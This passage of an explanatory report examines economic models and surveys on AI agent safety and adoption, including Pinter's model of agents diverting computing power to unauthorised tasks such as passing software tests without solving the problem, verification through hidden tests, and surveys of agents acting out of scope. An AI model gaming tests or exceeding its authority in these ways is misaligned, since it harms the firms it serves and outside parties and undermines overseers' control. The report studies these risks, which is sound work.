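If the law requires deployers to reach 0.49, the provider can stop its safety work, because the deployer must reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market. The provider's profit rises to 0.245, the deployer's falls to about 0.005, and the product is slightly less safe than before. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect, so a rule could reduce safety by up to a quarter. A minimum above 0.50 can't reduce it. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this type of model, some weak minimum reduces safety for every division of revenue that gives both parties a share.

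Rules for both parties work much better. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the deployer must reach 1, safety doubles and each party earns 0.25, more than without regulation. The parties couldn't achieve this with an informal promise, because the deployer would gain by doing less once the provider had finished its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies call for regulation of their own industry.

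In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety requirement below the level deployers already choose has no effect, and a higher one never reduces the provider's investment, so weak rules don't backfire. He attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simplified cost function and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly.

The timing of the bargaining seems especially important. In Tsoy's model, the parties negotiate the fee after the provider has invested, so if the provider's work saves a deployer money on meeting the standard, the provider can charge for part of the saving. In the other model, the parties agree on how to divide the revenue before the provider invests. Once the deployer has to meet the minimum, extra safety work by the provider adds nothing to revenue, so the provider has no reason to do it. A provider that takes a fixed share of its customers'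 sales is more likely to do less safety work under a weak rule than one that negotiates a price after customers have tested its model. A weak minimum set by an insurer as a condition of cover could have the same effect.

### Agents that divert computing power

The accidents in Tsoy's model are errors, whereas Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models agents that do something their owners did not authorise. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

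In the model, a company gives an agent control over a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent uses part of it for useful work and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task, such as passing a software test without solving the underlying problem. The company then hires workers, who produce more when they have more useful AI. Finally, a disaster may destroy part of the whole economy's output, and it becomes more likely as agents across all companies divert more capacity.

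The agent's objective is the sum of its company's expected profit and a score for the unauthorised task. Each additional unit of diverted capacity adds less to the score than the one before. If the agent diverts any capacity, it stops where

m × (profit from one more unit of useful capacity) = ψ / (d₀ + d)

The left side is the expected profit lost by diverting one more unit, where *m* is the share of profit that the company expects to keep after allowing for a disaster. The right side is the gain in score, where *d* is the capacity already diverted, *ψ* is the weight of the score in the agent's objective, and *d₀* determines how quickly the extra score declines. If the left side is at least as large as the right when *d* = 0, the agent does only useful work, even if its objective is misaligned.

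In this model, market prices discourage AI agents from diverting capacity away from useful work. Diversion leaves workers with a smaller supply of useful AI, so companies want fewer workers and wages fall. The remaining useful AI becomes more profitable, both because it is scarcer and because labour is cheaper. Since profit is part of the agents' objective, they have more reason to return to useful work.

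The risk of disaster weakens this effect. Diversion makes a disaster more likely, which reduces companies' expected profit but not the agent's score. Useful work becomes less attractive by comparison, so agents divert more. This feedback depends on the assumption that a disaster reduces profits by a larger proportion than it reduces the score, and it would disappear if both fell by the same proportion.

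Each agent's best choice thus depends on what all the others do, and the economy can settle in more than one state. Pinter gives an example in which a disaster destroys 99% of output and the economy has three equilibria. The other figures in the table follow from his equations.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Share of profit the company expects to keep | Profit from one more unit of useful AI (1 = no diversion) | The same, allowing for disaster |
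|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| 35% | 83% | 18% | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| 87% | 99% | 2.3% | 5.2 | 0.12 |

At 35% diversion, scarcity and lower wages have raised the profit from another unit of useful AI by about 40%. But companies expect to keep only 18% of that profit, so the incentive to do useful work has fallen to a quarter of its original strength. This middle equilibrium is unstable, so small errors in what agents expect of each other grow. Around the other two equilibria, such errors shrink, so the same economy with the same agents could end up with either very little diversion or a great deal. No single company could move the economy from high diversion to low, because each has a negligible effect on the total risk.

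The disciplining effect of prices depends on the strong assumption that an agent's objective includes its company's profit at current wages and prices. Pinter suggests this might happen if the company's revenue pays for the agent's computing power. But he has no data on whether real agents divert less when wages fall, and he suggests that future work estimate how agents respond to market prices.

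### Why more checking may not help

In Pinter's model, companies can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for code that doesn't do its job. More verification reduces the weight of the unauthorised score in the agent's objective, so diversion falls. One might expect companies to buy too little verification, since safer agents also benefit everyone else.

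However, each company estimates the benefit of verification at current wages. When all companies verify more, their agents do more useful work, which raises demand for labour and therefore wages. Useful AI then becomes less profitable, and agents return some of their capacity to the unauthorised task. As a result, output rises less than each company expected when it paid for the tests. Without the risk of a shared disaster, companies would spend slightly too much on verification, and welfare would rise if they all spent slightly less.

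With such a risk, verification has two further benefits that companies ignore. It makes a disaster less likely, and the lower risk encourages agents to do useful work. These benefits may or may not outweigh the effect of higher wages, so extra spending on verification can raise or lower welfare.

Pinter gets a clearer result when companies pay for verification by buying slightly less AI capacity. Diversion and the risk of disaster fall, but useful output doesn't, because better control makes up for the smaller capacity. If companies start from what they would choose for themselves, a small shift of this kind raises welfare as long as the feedback from common risk is not too strong. A company that moves part of its AI budget from capacity to controlling its agents would therefore do more good than one that adds controls while expanding as planned.

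The model also gives a reason to think companies expand their use of AI too much. Each company ignores the effect of its own investment on wages and on the risk of disaster. In one of Pinter's examples, companies install 1 unit of capacity when about 0.86 would be best. Companies also adopt AI too fast in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, though agents' response to prices plays no part in it.

This result can reverse when there are two industries. Suppose one makes software and the other makes devices that need it. More AI capacity in the device industry makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, which draws software agents back to useful work. In Pinter's numerical example, total diversion falls and welfare rises. A small charge on AI capacity in that example raises welfare if it applies to one industry but lowers it if it applies to the other. Whether caution helps may therefore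 depend on which industries are cautious.

### Estimates from AI models

To estimate realistic values roughly, Pinter asked four AI models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) to assess a hypothetical population of 10,000 software companies over one year, and collected three responses from each. He mainly asked how much capacity agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss (an event that destroys at least 5% of total output) would be if they diverted 10%, and how much income people would keep after such a loss.

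With the central answers, each of the 12 responses leads to a single equilibrium with little diversion: agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, and the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Feedback from common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. If these figures were right, the state in which agents divert most of their capacity would not be a present danger.

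But the low diversion comes mostly from the inputs. The AI models estimated that agents would divert 1% to 6.5% of capacity without common risk. Pinter used equations to test whether the feedback would greatly amplify those estimates, and it added very little. The AI models also interpreted diversion differently, some as manipulating tests inside a company and others as interfering with shared systems. Pinter could not verify exactly which model versions produced the answers.

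Less favourable answers lead to much worse results. In two of the 36 scenarios in the responses, the chance of a common loss is about 68% and 83%. Pinter also found a combination of values, all within the ranges given in one response, that has three equilibria. No AI model proposed that combination, and the survey doesn't show how likely it is. He calls the exercise exploratory, and it can't replace measurements of what deployed agents do.

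### Who is hurt and what buyers know

Tsoy's and Pinter's results differ mostly because the harm falls on different people in their models. In Tsoy's main model, the deployer pays for its own accidents, so it has a good reason to prevent them, and competition strengthens that reason. An extension adds harm to customers, but not to anyone outside the market. In Pinter's model, a disaster reduces the income of workers and owners throughout the economy, including at companies whose agents behaved well. Pinter cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example of agents affecting systems outside their own firm.

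A bank whose agent gives customers wrong answers is close to the first case, because it loses business and can pay its provider for a more accurate model. A company whose agent damages systems that many others use is closer to the second. Its own share of the damage may be small, so even a careful company will do less to prevent it than the others would want. Losses like the bank's give a provider much more reason to improve its product than damage that falls mostly on others.

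Both models also assume companies know a great deal. Tsoy's deployers know how much the provider has invested in safety before they agree on a fee. Pinter's owners know their agent's objective and can predict how much capacity it will divert, but they cannot prevent this without paying for verification. Real buyers may not know whether an agent will exceed its authority until it does.

If deployers in Tsoy's model could not observe the provider's safety work before agreeing on a subscription fee, the fee could not depend on that work. The provider would then gain nothing from it in a single sale and would do as little as possible. Reliable outside tests could restore some of the incentive, as could the provider's reputation if customers come back. A certificate would help only if it distinguished safer AI models from less safe ones.

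Pinter's model includes no AI provider that could respond to customers. The agent's objective is fixed unless its owner pays to verify its work, and Pinter leaves competition between providers to future research. He suggests that if companies could see which agents divert less and switch to them, this could discipline agents alongside market prices. But a company choosing between providers would still weigh only its own losses, so it might favor an agent that wastes little of the company's computing power over one that is careful with other people's systems.

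## Surveys of why firms hold back from AI

Many companies don't use AI because they see nothing for it to do. This is one of the most common reasons companies give in surveys that sample the whole economy, though economic models of AI adoption usually start from a company that wants to use AI but fears a loss. In surveys that software vendors paid for, security is usually the top reason or close to it. Both results can be accurate, because the researchers asked different people different questions.

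### What firms told the Census Bureau

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI in a survey it runs every two weeks, and from November 2025 to February 2026 it added a longer set of questions. It contacted about 1.2 million businesses, and roughly 117,000 (10%) responded, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026).

The Bureau asked firms that did not plan to use AI in the next six months why they had no such plans. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI* (Smith, 2026) reports the main answers from that state. The last column of the table is calculated from the 56.4% of the state's firms that had no plans to use AI.

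| Reason | Share of firms not planning to use AI | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 63% | 36% |
| Lack of knowledge | 22% | 12% |
| Privacy or security | 22% | 12% |
| Technology not mature enough | 13% | 7% |
| Too expensive | 7% | 4% |
| Lack of skilled staff | 6% | 3% |

North Carolina firms seem fairly representative of firms nationally. The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* compares the state with the country on six measures of AI use and plans, and the two never differ by more than one percentage point. Nationally, 56.2% of firms had no plans to use AI. The six measures do not include reasons for not using AI, so those reasons could differ more between the state and the country.

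About one in eight North Carolina firms have no plans to use AI and give privacy or security as a reason. Probably far fewer would start using AI if those concerns were resolved. Smith notes in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* that firms could choose more than one reason. A firm that also thinks AI does not apply to its business would still have no use for it.

But the Bureau did not put this question to the 21% of firms that were unsure whether they would use AI, and caution may be more common among them. It also left out firms that already use AI but keep it away from some of their work, such as a company that has bought the best available agent but only lets it write drafts.

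Most of the firms are also very small. In the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), the economist John Haltiwanger, who worked on the Census questions, says that 90% of US firms have fewer than 20 employees and that these firms account for about a fifth of employment. Nationally, 18% of firms with one to four employees use AI, compared with 31% of those with at least 250. A restaurant with four employees counts as much toward the 63% as a bank with 40,000, so large companies, which are the most likely customers for expensive agents, have almost no effect on that figure.

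### Firms that have thought about AI

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 financial executives at US companies, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Half of the companies had 118 employees or more. About 59% of the companies surveyed had invested in AI during 2025, and the researchers asked the others why they had not.

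The most common reason, chosen by 42% of companies, was that the technology was too immature. An untrained workforce and privacy concerns followed at 36% each, and 33% were uncertain what AI could do. 21% said that AI was not applicable in their industry, a third of the share in North Carolina. The percentages for all the reasons add up to more than 200%, so companies chose more than two on average.

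Immaturity and uncertain capabilities are good reasons to wait for information, as in the example of the agent over three years, and most of these companies seem to have been waiting. The share expecting to invest in 2026 was 85%, so unless many companies stopped investing, about two-thirds of those that held back in 2025 planned to start the next year. Their reasons may have delayed their first investment without reducing how many companies eventually invest. However, the question was about spending, so a company whose staff used a free chatbot could count as holding back, and a company that bought a few subscriptions could count as an investor.

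Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, surveys firms with at least ten employees about AI. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, explains how much the survey's results depend on which firms one counts. In 2025, among firms that had considered AI but did not use it, 70% cited a lack of expertise, 54% unclear legal consequences and 53% data protection and privacy. These firms made up only 11.1% of all firms surveyed, so those that cited privacy were about 6% of the total.

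| Survey | Firms that gave reasons | Share of them naming privacy | The same as a share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, North Carolina | Those not planning to use AI | 22% (privacy or security) | 12% |
| Baslandze and colleagues, US | Those that did not invest in AI in 2025 | 36% | 15% |
| Eurostat, European Union | Non-users that had considered AI | 53% | 6% |

The European survey has the highest percentage in the third column and the lowest in the fourth. The two American figures, 22% and 36%, are close once both are converted to shares of all firms. The closeness is partly luck, since the samples and questions differ, but it suggests that privacy keeps a minority of firms from AI in each case.

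The European figures may also understate how many firms see no use for AI, because firms that never considered it gave no reason for not using it. Such firms are common, and many of them would presumably have told the Census Bureau that AI did not apply to their business. Markeviciute (2026), in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, reports that only 2.09% of medium-sized firms and 1.55% of large ones said that AI was not useful to them. These low shares don't show that most businesses understand that AI might be useful, as the paper infers.

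The European data suggest that larger firms are more likely to cite privacy as a reason for not using AI. In Markeviciute's figures, 7.95% of firms with 50 to 249 employees cite it, compared with 9.31% of those with 250 or more. Since 55% of the large firms already use AI, the 9.31% amounts to about a fifth of the large firms that do not. The same calculation gives about 11% of non-users among medium-sized firms and 7% among all firms with at least ten employees.

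Large firms are not necessarily three times as worried about privacy. Large non-users are also more than twice as likely as non-users in general to name a lack of expertise, probably because more of them have considered AI and can give specific objections. Small firms more often have no opinion. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a European Central Bank study of about 6,000 firms in 12 euro area countries. Firms that used little or no AI most often named a lack of skills, followed by privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems, while smaller firms were more likely to call AI irrelevant.

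### Questions about AI and questions about agents

These firms were all answering questions about AI in general, so a company that named privacy may have been thinking of employees who paste customer records into a chatbot, not of an agent that might delete a database. Most firms know AI mainly through chatbots. Bonney and colleagues found that among firms whose workers use generative AI, 85% use it for writing or editing.

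Surveys on the same subject can get different answers if their questions are worded differently. Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI in producing goods or services. It now asks about any business function, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A firm that uses AI only for its accounts might well have answered "no" to the old question and "yes" to the new one.

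Official statistics so far include little about AI agents. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) counts firms that use any of a list of technologies, such as large language models and image processing, and is still exploring how to measure agentic workflows. In June 2026, 41% of firms with ten or more employees reported that nothing had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI in the previous three months. For the rest, the main obstacles were cost and a lack of expertise.

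*AI Adoption Research*, an earlier survey commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), did separate agents from other AI. Between February and May 2025, interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses with at least five employees and asked to speak to the person responsible for technology. About 16% of the businesses used AI, and 7% of those used agentic AI, or roughly one business in a hundred. Businesses reported significant barriers more often for agentic AI (32%) than for tools that process and generate text (18%).

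This supports the idea that agents are harder to adopt than chatbots, but not that security is the reason. The 32% may also rest on a small number of answers, because so few businesses had agents in early 2025. Agents have also improved a lot since then.

DSIT's results on AI in general may understate concerns about security and privacy, because the list of possible answers included neither. The main obstacles were that businesses had identified no use for AI (71%) and had limited skills (60%). A business worried about security or privacy had to choose something close, such as unclear regulation (28%) or ethical concerns (22%), or mention the worry under "other".

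DSIT also asked businesses how significant each obstacle they had named was. Ethical concerns ranked first, with 80% of the businesses that named them calling them significant. But only 22% of businesses had named them, so about 18% of all businesses had a significant ethical concern, compared with about 44% for which the lack of a use was significant. DSIT's finding that ethical concerns are the most significant barrier is correct for the businesses that have them, but it would be a poor description of why British firms in general do not use AI.

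The interviewers then held longer interviews with 100 of the businesses. Data security and the accuracy of outputs were the most common difficulties in using AI safely, but most businesses said their concerns neither prevented nor delayed its use. Some preferred to wait until others had tried and tested a technology. An architecture practice asked who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building's design, which better software alone would not settle.

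Of the businesses that had adopted AI, 71% had considered it for about a year beforehand and 11% for about two years. These figures are based on rounded recollections and leave out businesses that are still waiting. They also mostly concern text tools, so a company might take longer to approve an agent with access to its payments.

### Surveys that software companies paid for

Companies that sell products for agents have surveyed people specifically about agents, and their respondents are much closer to the technology than the average business owner. Mitchell (2026), in *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out*, reports that an independent research firm carried out a survey in December 2025 for Apono, which sells software that controls what people and agents may access. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolation from each other, surveyed developers and decision makers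 for its report on the state of agentic AI. Digital Commerce 360 describes a survey by CrewAI, which sells software for building and managing agents. Amazon Web Services and the automation company Workato funded a July 2025 survey by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services. Lichtenberg (2025) gives the results in *HBR*, an article for Fortune.

| Sponsor | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
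|---|---|---|---|
| Apono | 250 senior cybersecurity professionals at organisations with 250 or more employees | Whether security and data concerns had slowed agent projects, added review steps or reduced their scope | 98% |
| Docker | More than 800 developers and decision makers | The top blocker when building agents | 40% named security |
| CrewAI | 500 senior executives at organisations with at least 5,000 employees | The top factor in choosing an agent platform | 34% named security and governance |
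| Workato and Amazon Web Services | 603 business and technology leaders | The main challenges to wider adoption | 31% named cybersecurity and privacy |

Apono's 98% is the most striking number but the least informative about delay. According to 24x7, a trade magazine, it combines the 77% of respondents who reported moderate slowdowns or added scrutiny with the 21% who reported significant delays or reduced scope. Each group therefore includes both slower adoption and changes in how agents are used. A company that launched an agent on schedule would still count in the 77% if it required a person to approve the agent's work, or in the 21% if it limited the agent to read-only access.

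These companies may therefore all have started on time, though that is unlikely. Apono nevertheless announced that 98% of cybersecurity leaders "are slowing" the adoption of agentic AI. The survey would have been more useful with separate questions about whether the start date had changed, by how many months, and what the agent could do when it started.

The respondents' jobs also matter. A head of security answers for breaches and gets little credit for a product launch, so they may consider a project risky when the head of sales considers it overdue. All of Apono's respondents agreed that attacks on agents' workflows would be more damaging than traditional cyberattacks, so this answer cannot explain why some companies hold back and others do not.

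In Docker's survey, 60% of organisations already had agents in production, though a third of these were at an early stage. For them, security was an obstacle to expanding their use of agents. Docker's results on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools and data, suggest that some teams go ahead anyway. Two-thirds of respondents who had made more progress with agents actively used the protocol. Docker describes most teams as in "leap-of-faith mode", because they adopt it without the security guarantees they would expect from mature systems.

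CrewAI's respondents ranked security and governance first when choosing a platform, but the top obstacles they listed were preparing and integrating data (35%), insufficient skills (33%), the limits of the technology (27%) and budgets (25%). If these answers are right, worry about control affects which supplier a large company chooses more than whether it uses agents. Suppliers would then have a reason to compete on offering control, or at least on appearing to offer it.

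CrewAI's figures should be treated with some caution, however. Only 65% of respondents said that their organisations were using agents, yet 81% said that adoption was fully scaled or expanding. Some executives must have understood the two questions differently or counted plans as progress. All 500 also planned to expand their use of agents in 2026, a result that favours CrewAI, which sells agent software.

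The Harvard Business Review survey has the clearest evidence that caution changes how companies use agents. Only 6% of respondents fully trusted agents to run core business processes alone. Another 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised or less important uses, while 10% had considered agents and decided against them. Restricting agents was thus about eight times as common as rejecting them, and 72% of respondents thought the benefits outweighed the risks. The survey measured trust in mid-2025, and some respondents had not deployed any agents to restrict.

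### Why the percentages differ

Much of the gap between 98% and 31% probably comes from how the surveys asked the question. Apono counted a concern if it had any effect on a project, while Docker counted it only if it was the top blocker. A company that added a security review but whose biggest problem was messy data would be in Apono's 98% but not in Docker's 40%. When respondents can choose several reasons, as in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, a moderate worry can get a high percentage because people can choose it alongside their bigger worries.

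Much of the remaining difference comes from who was surveyed. The Census Bureau collected its reasons from firms with no plans to use AI, most of them tiny, whereas the vendors mostly surveyed people at organisations already building or buying agents. Few of these people would say agents did not apply to their business. Haltiwanger makes a similar point about surveys of AI use. When he and his colleagues looked at larger firms in sectors that use AI heavily, they found adoption rates of 50% to 70% in their Census data, similar to those in surveys of executives.

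A survey's sponsor can get a result that suits it without falsifying anything, because it can choose the audience, the questions and the possible answers. Apono, which sells access controls, found that companies lack them. Docker, which sells isolated environments, concluded that companies need platforms that are secure by default. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, polled more than 900 leaders of agent projects, and Quinn's *Only 13% of Firms Use Fully Autonomous AI* reports that they were stalling because they could not govern, validate or safely scale their agents. These companies may have chosen their products because customers really do have these problems, so their interest in the results is a stronger reason to doubt the size of the numbers than to doubt that firms are worried.

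Independent surveys have a related weakness, because people prefer answers that make them look good. According to TechInformed, the Federal Reserve gives this as one reason surveys of AI use disagree, along with differences in what respondents know about their own firms. Respondents may cite security because it is a more respectable reason for holding back than a manager's fear of blame.

European Central Bank researchers found that firms' plans to invest in AI depend partly on what they believe their competitors are doing, an influence that lists of obstacles seldom include. In the researchers' December 2025 survey, about 80% of firms underestimated how many similar firms used AI, with an average gap of about 18 percentage points. When the researchers told a random selection of firms about their competitors' past investments in AI, those firms raised their forecasts of future adoption by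 roughly 4 percentage points and their own planned investment by nearly 2 points.

The information was given to firms at random, so it almost certainly caused the change in plans. Some firms were apparently holding back partly because they thought others were too, which is not among the reasons firms most often give. Learning otherwise may have made them fear falling behind, or feel safer adopting AI when others had. The experiment cannot separate these motives, and it measured plans, not spending. It also concerned AI in general, and news that rivals had adopted agents could have a different effect if it came with reports of accidents.

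### A forecast of cancelled projects

Gartner, a research and advisory company, predicted in June 2025 that businesses would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. It gave three causes: rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. Only the last has much to do with caution, and Gartner did not say what share of cancellations each would cause, though people often cite the forecast as evidence that companies can't control agents. If cost caused nearly all the cancellations, the forecast would be correct but would not support the idea that fear of agents slows their spread.

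A company can also cancel projects without giving up on agents. It might start ten projects, cancel five, and put the money into the five that worked. Its cancellation rate would be above Gartner's figure, yet it would be using more agents than before. Companies that try many cheap experiments should expect to cancel many of them, and Gans's argument for learning by doing implies that some of these failures are worth their cost.

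The forecast has more than a year to run, and the surveys give only indirect evidence of whether it is on track. The executives in CrewAI's survey all planned to expand their use of agents, which is compatible with any rate of cancellation. The 10% in the Harvard Business Review survey who decided not to proceed had only considered agents, so many of them may never have had a project to cancel. A proper test would follow a set of projects from the start and record when and why each one ended. It would also count projects that continued with the agent's powers reduced, since a company that removes an agent's access to live systems has acted on its worries without cancelling the project.

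## How firms limit the agents they have deployed

Most companies with working AI agents plan the agent's steps in advance. In 16 of the 20 deployments that Pan and colleagues examined in 2025, the agent followed a workflow set by its developers. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but can't pursue a different goal. Only one of the 20 agents could explore freely, and it worked in a sandbox cut off from live systems, where its output had to pass strict automated tests.

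Runs are also short. Most deployed agents in the accompanying survey took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. The interviewed teams described several other limits, but each still lets some errors through.

| Limit | How a team used it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The agent investigates failures and writes bug reports for engineers | A wrong diagnosis |
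| Rule checks before changes go live | The agent works in a sandbox, and software tests its changes against fixed rules | An error that no rule covers |
| A simplified interface | The agent uses a small set of commands that hide the details of the live system | Misuse of a permitted command |
| Access that mirrors the user's | The agent can open only what the employee using it could open | Anything harmful that the employee has permission to do |
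| Internal use first | Employees use the agent before customers do | An error that employees miss |

### Unreliable agents or fear of losing control

Pan and colleagues attribute these limits mainly to the unreliability of agents. Teams said they capped the number of steps because problems were complex, the agent's planning was unpredictable and long runs took too much time. The survey answers fit this account, since practitioners ranked technical performance well ahead of compliance and governance. However, the respondents built agents, and a company's lawyers or security staff might well have ranked these differently.

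Some limits that look like caution about agents are ordinary business practice, which a company would keep even if its agent never made a mistake. It would probably drop the cap on steps, but it would still give the agent no more access than the user has, because even a perfectly accurate agent could otherwise show an employee a salary file that the employee has no right to see. Companies apply the same access rules to their staff, and software companies also test and review code that people write.

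Ten steps may not be a tight limit either. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent Claude Code and finds that each user instruction set off around ten actions on average. Those users could let the agent run much longer, and it sometimes took more than 100. A company whose agent stops after eight steps may have given it a short task. But Pan and colleagues also found that research prototypes take many more steps than deployed agents, which suggests that some teams do reduce the number of steps before release.

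A fixed workflow can also delay the adoption of newer AI models. Developers fit their instructions and tests to the behaviour of one model, and these can stop working when a more capable model replaces it. One interviewed team kept running old models alongside new ones for this reason. A company that chose the best model available when it built an agent may therefore fall behind, even if nobody there is worried about the new model.

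The survey's main results cover only the 86 of 306 respondents who had an agent in production or a pilot, and fewer than 86 answered each question. Many respondents came through events and networks connected to the University of California, Berkeley. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### Agents that companies can build but not use

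Some companies have built agents that they can't put into regular use. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. They placed each company on a six-level scale by the most advanced practice in its normal work.

| Level | Use of AI | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Employees use AI tools that the company has not provided | 0 |
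| 1 | The company provides AI assistants | 7 |
| 2 | Agents handle specific tasks, such as code review | 4 |
| 3 | Agents under human direction divide work among themselves | 1 |
| 4 | Agents build complete software from a general request | 0 |
| 5 | Agents monitor, repair and rewrite software by themselves | 0 |

Four of the 12 companies had experiments that went beyond their normal practice. Practitioners described four recurring barriers to going further:

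- **Context:** a company scatters its knowledge across code, documents and regulations, and an agent can't take in enough of it at once.
- **Proprietary content:** AI models perform poorly on programming languages, hardware and procedures that exist only inside the company.
- **Unpredictability:** the same request can produce different results, and tests can't establish that a result does what the company intended.
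- **Confidentiality:** some data may not leave the company's premises.

This list does not include fear that an agent will exceed its authority. Confidentiality comes closest, and it directly keeps frontier models out because companies that can't send data to an outside provider often run smaller models on their own machines. One company with its own languages and hardware did this, and its agents reportedly cut the time to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours, so a weaker model under tight limits was still very useful.

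Even an agent that fails only once in 10,000 cases could be unacceptable if nobody can say which cases those are. At a company under safety regulation, an experimental group of agents broke down possible malfunctions, judged how severe each would be and produced a table of requirements. The company could not use the system for safety work without documented limits on how it behaves. One participant explained that people who want to use a tool for this work "need to know what are the bugs or the weaknesses in that tool".

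This motive differs from concern about a high error rate and from fear of disobedience. A company held back by it would respond to better ways of testing agents, but might not respond to a more accurate model. The study is small, though. The researchers recruited people through professional networks that favoured companies already active in AI, and relied on what participants told them. Companies in the Software Center, an industrial research partnership, provided part of the researchers' funding.

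### Permission to look but not to act

Large companies that sell goods seem particularly reluctant to let agents do more than read information. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 60 senior technology executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. All of the wholesale companies, 90% of the retailers and 85% of the construction firms limited agents to looking things up. No company fully allowed autonomous action. Only 5% of retailers let agents act, and only with human approval, while 15% of construction firms gave agents no access.

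These same companies used AI widely. Wholesalers used it for 35 of the 75 tasks in the survey, and retailers and construction firms for about 31 each. Wholesalers were also the most likely to name semi-autonomous AI as their goal for the next five years. A count of companies using AI would not show the limits these companies place on agents.

The sample is small, though. If the 60 executives were spread evenly across the three industries, the 5% of retailers would be one company. PYMNTS also describes the access that wholesalers "would grant", so some answers may describe policies for agents that companies do not yet run.

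A much larger survey appears to contradict this one. The research firm Vanson Bourne asked 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue about five categories of AI (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). In each category, 54% to 59% said their AI could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval.

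Much of the difference probably comes from what the survey counted as AI. Its five categories included predictive analytics and robotic process automation (software that repeats fixed office procedures). Companies let such software run without review long before they had agents, because they know what it will do. The respondents were also managers describing their own teams, and they may not know exactly what their systems can do. Still, 87% wanted better ways to approve, monitor and control AI, which suggests few thought their existing limits were good enough.

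### Limits that companies don't enforce

Companies often have stricter rules for their agents than they enforce. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a survey of 202 technology and security leaders that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates conducted for the security company Cequence. About 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. But only 32.7% gave agents "least privilege", the minimum access for the task, and only 34.2% checked whether an agent had authority for an action at the time of the action.

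The headline 65% includes near misses. Of all respondents, 29% reported a measurable effect on their organisation, and 35.6% had caught a near miss before it did material harm. The two add up to the headline figure, so it appears that more than half of the organisations reporting incidents had stopped the agent in time. The figure also doesn't show how often agents knowingly exceeded their authority, because an agent can act out of scope when someone gives it the wrong permissions or unclear instructions.

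Many of the organisations had difficulty stopping an agent. About a third could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work, which is enough time for an agent to delete a great many records. About 47% lacked a reliable list of the agents they were running, which makes any other limit hard to enforce. Several companies now sell products to close these gaps, and Cequence has an interest in a survey that reports them.

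EMA also found evidence that caution stops some projects altogether. Companies had paused indefinitely or ended 30% of their agent pilots, and security was a major factor in 48.5% of these cases, or about 15% of all pilots. Many of the abandoned agents kept their passwords and access to live systems, so the companies lost the benefit of the agents but still faced the risk that an attacker would use that access.

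### What users allow Claude to do

Records from providers show what people let agents do, regardless of company policy. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action about twice as often as new users. This may overstate how much people change, because users who reach 750 sessions are those who kept using the product, and people who dislike unsupervised agents may have stopped much earlier. Claude Code also asked for approval of every action by default, so some users may have wanted to give it more autonomy from the start and only later changed the setting.

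Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with people limiting agents because agents make mistakes, though Anthropic's staff build the agent and know it unusually well.

How much an agent does on its own also depends on how well the user knows the task. In Anthropic's June study, agents took about five actions after an instruction from a novice and about 12 after one from an expert. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it.

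In a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible. A person was involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. One might expect the reverse if companies watched agents most closely where they could do the most damage. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

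### Approvals that people stop reading

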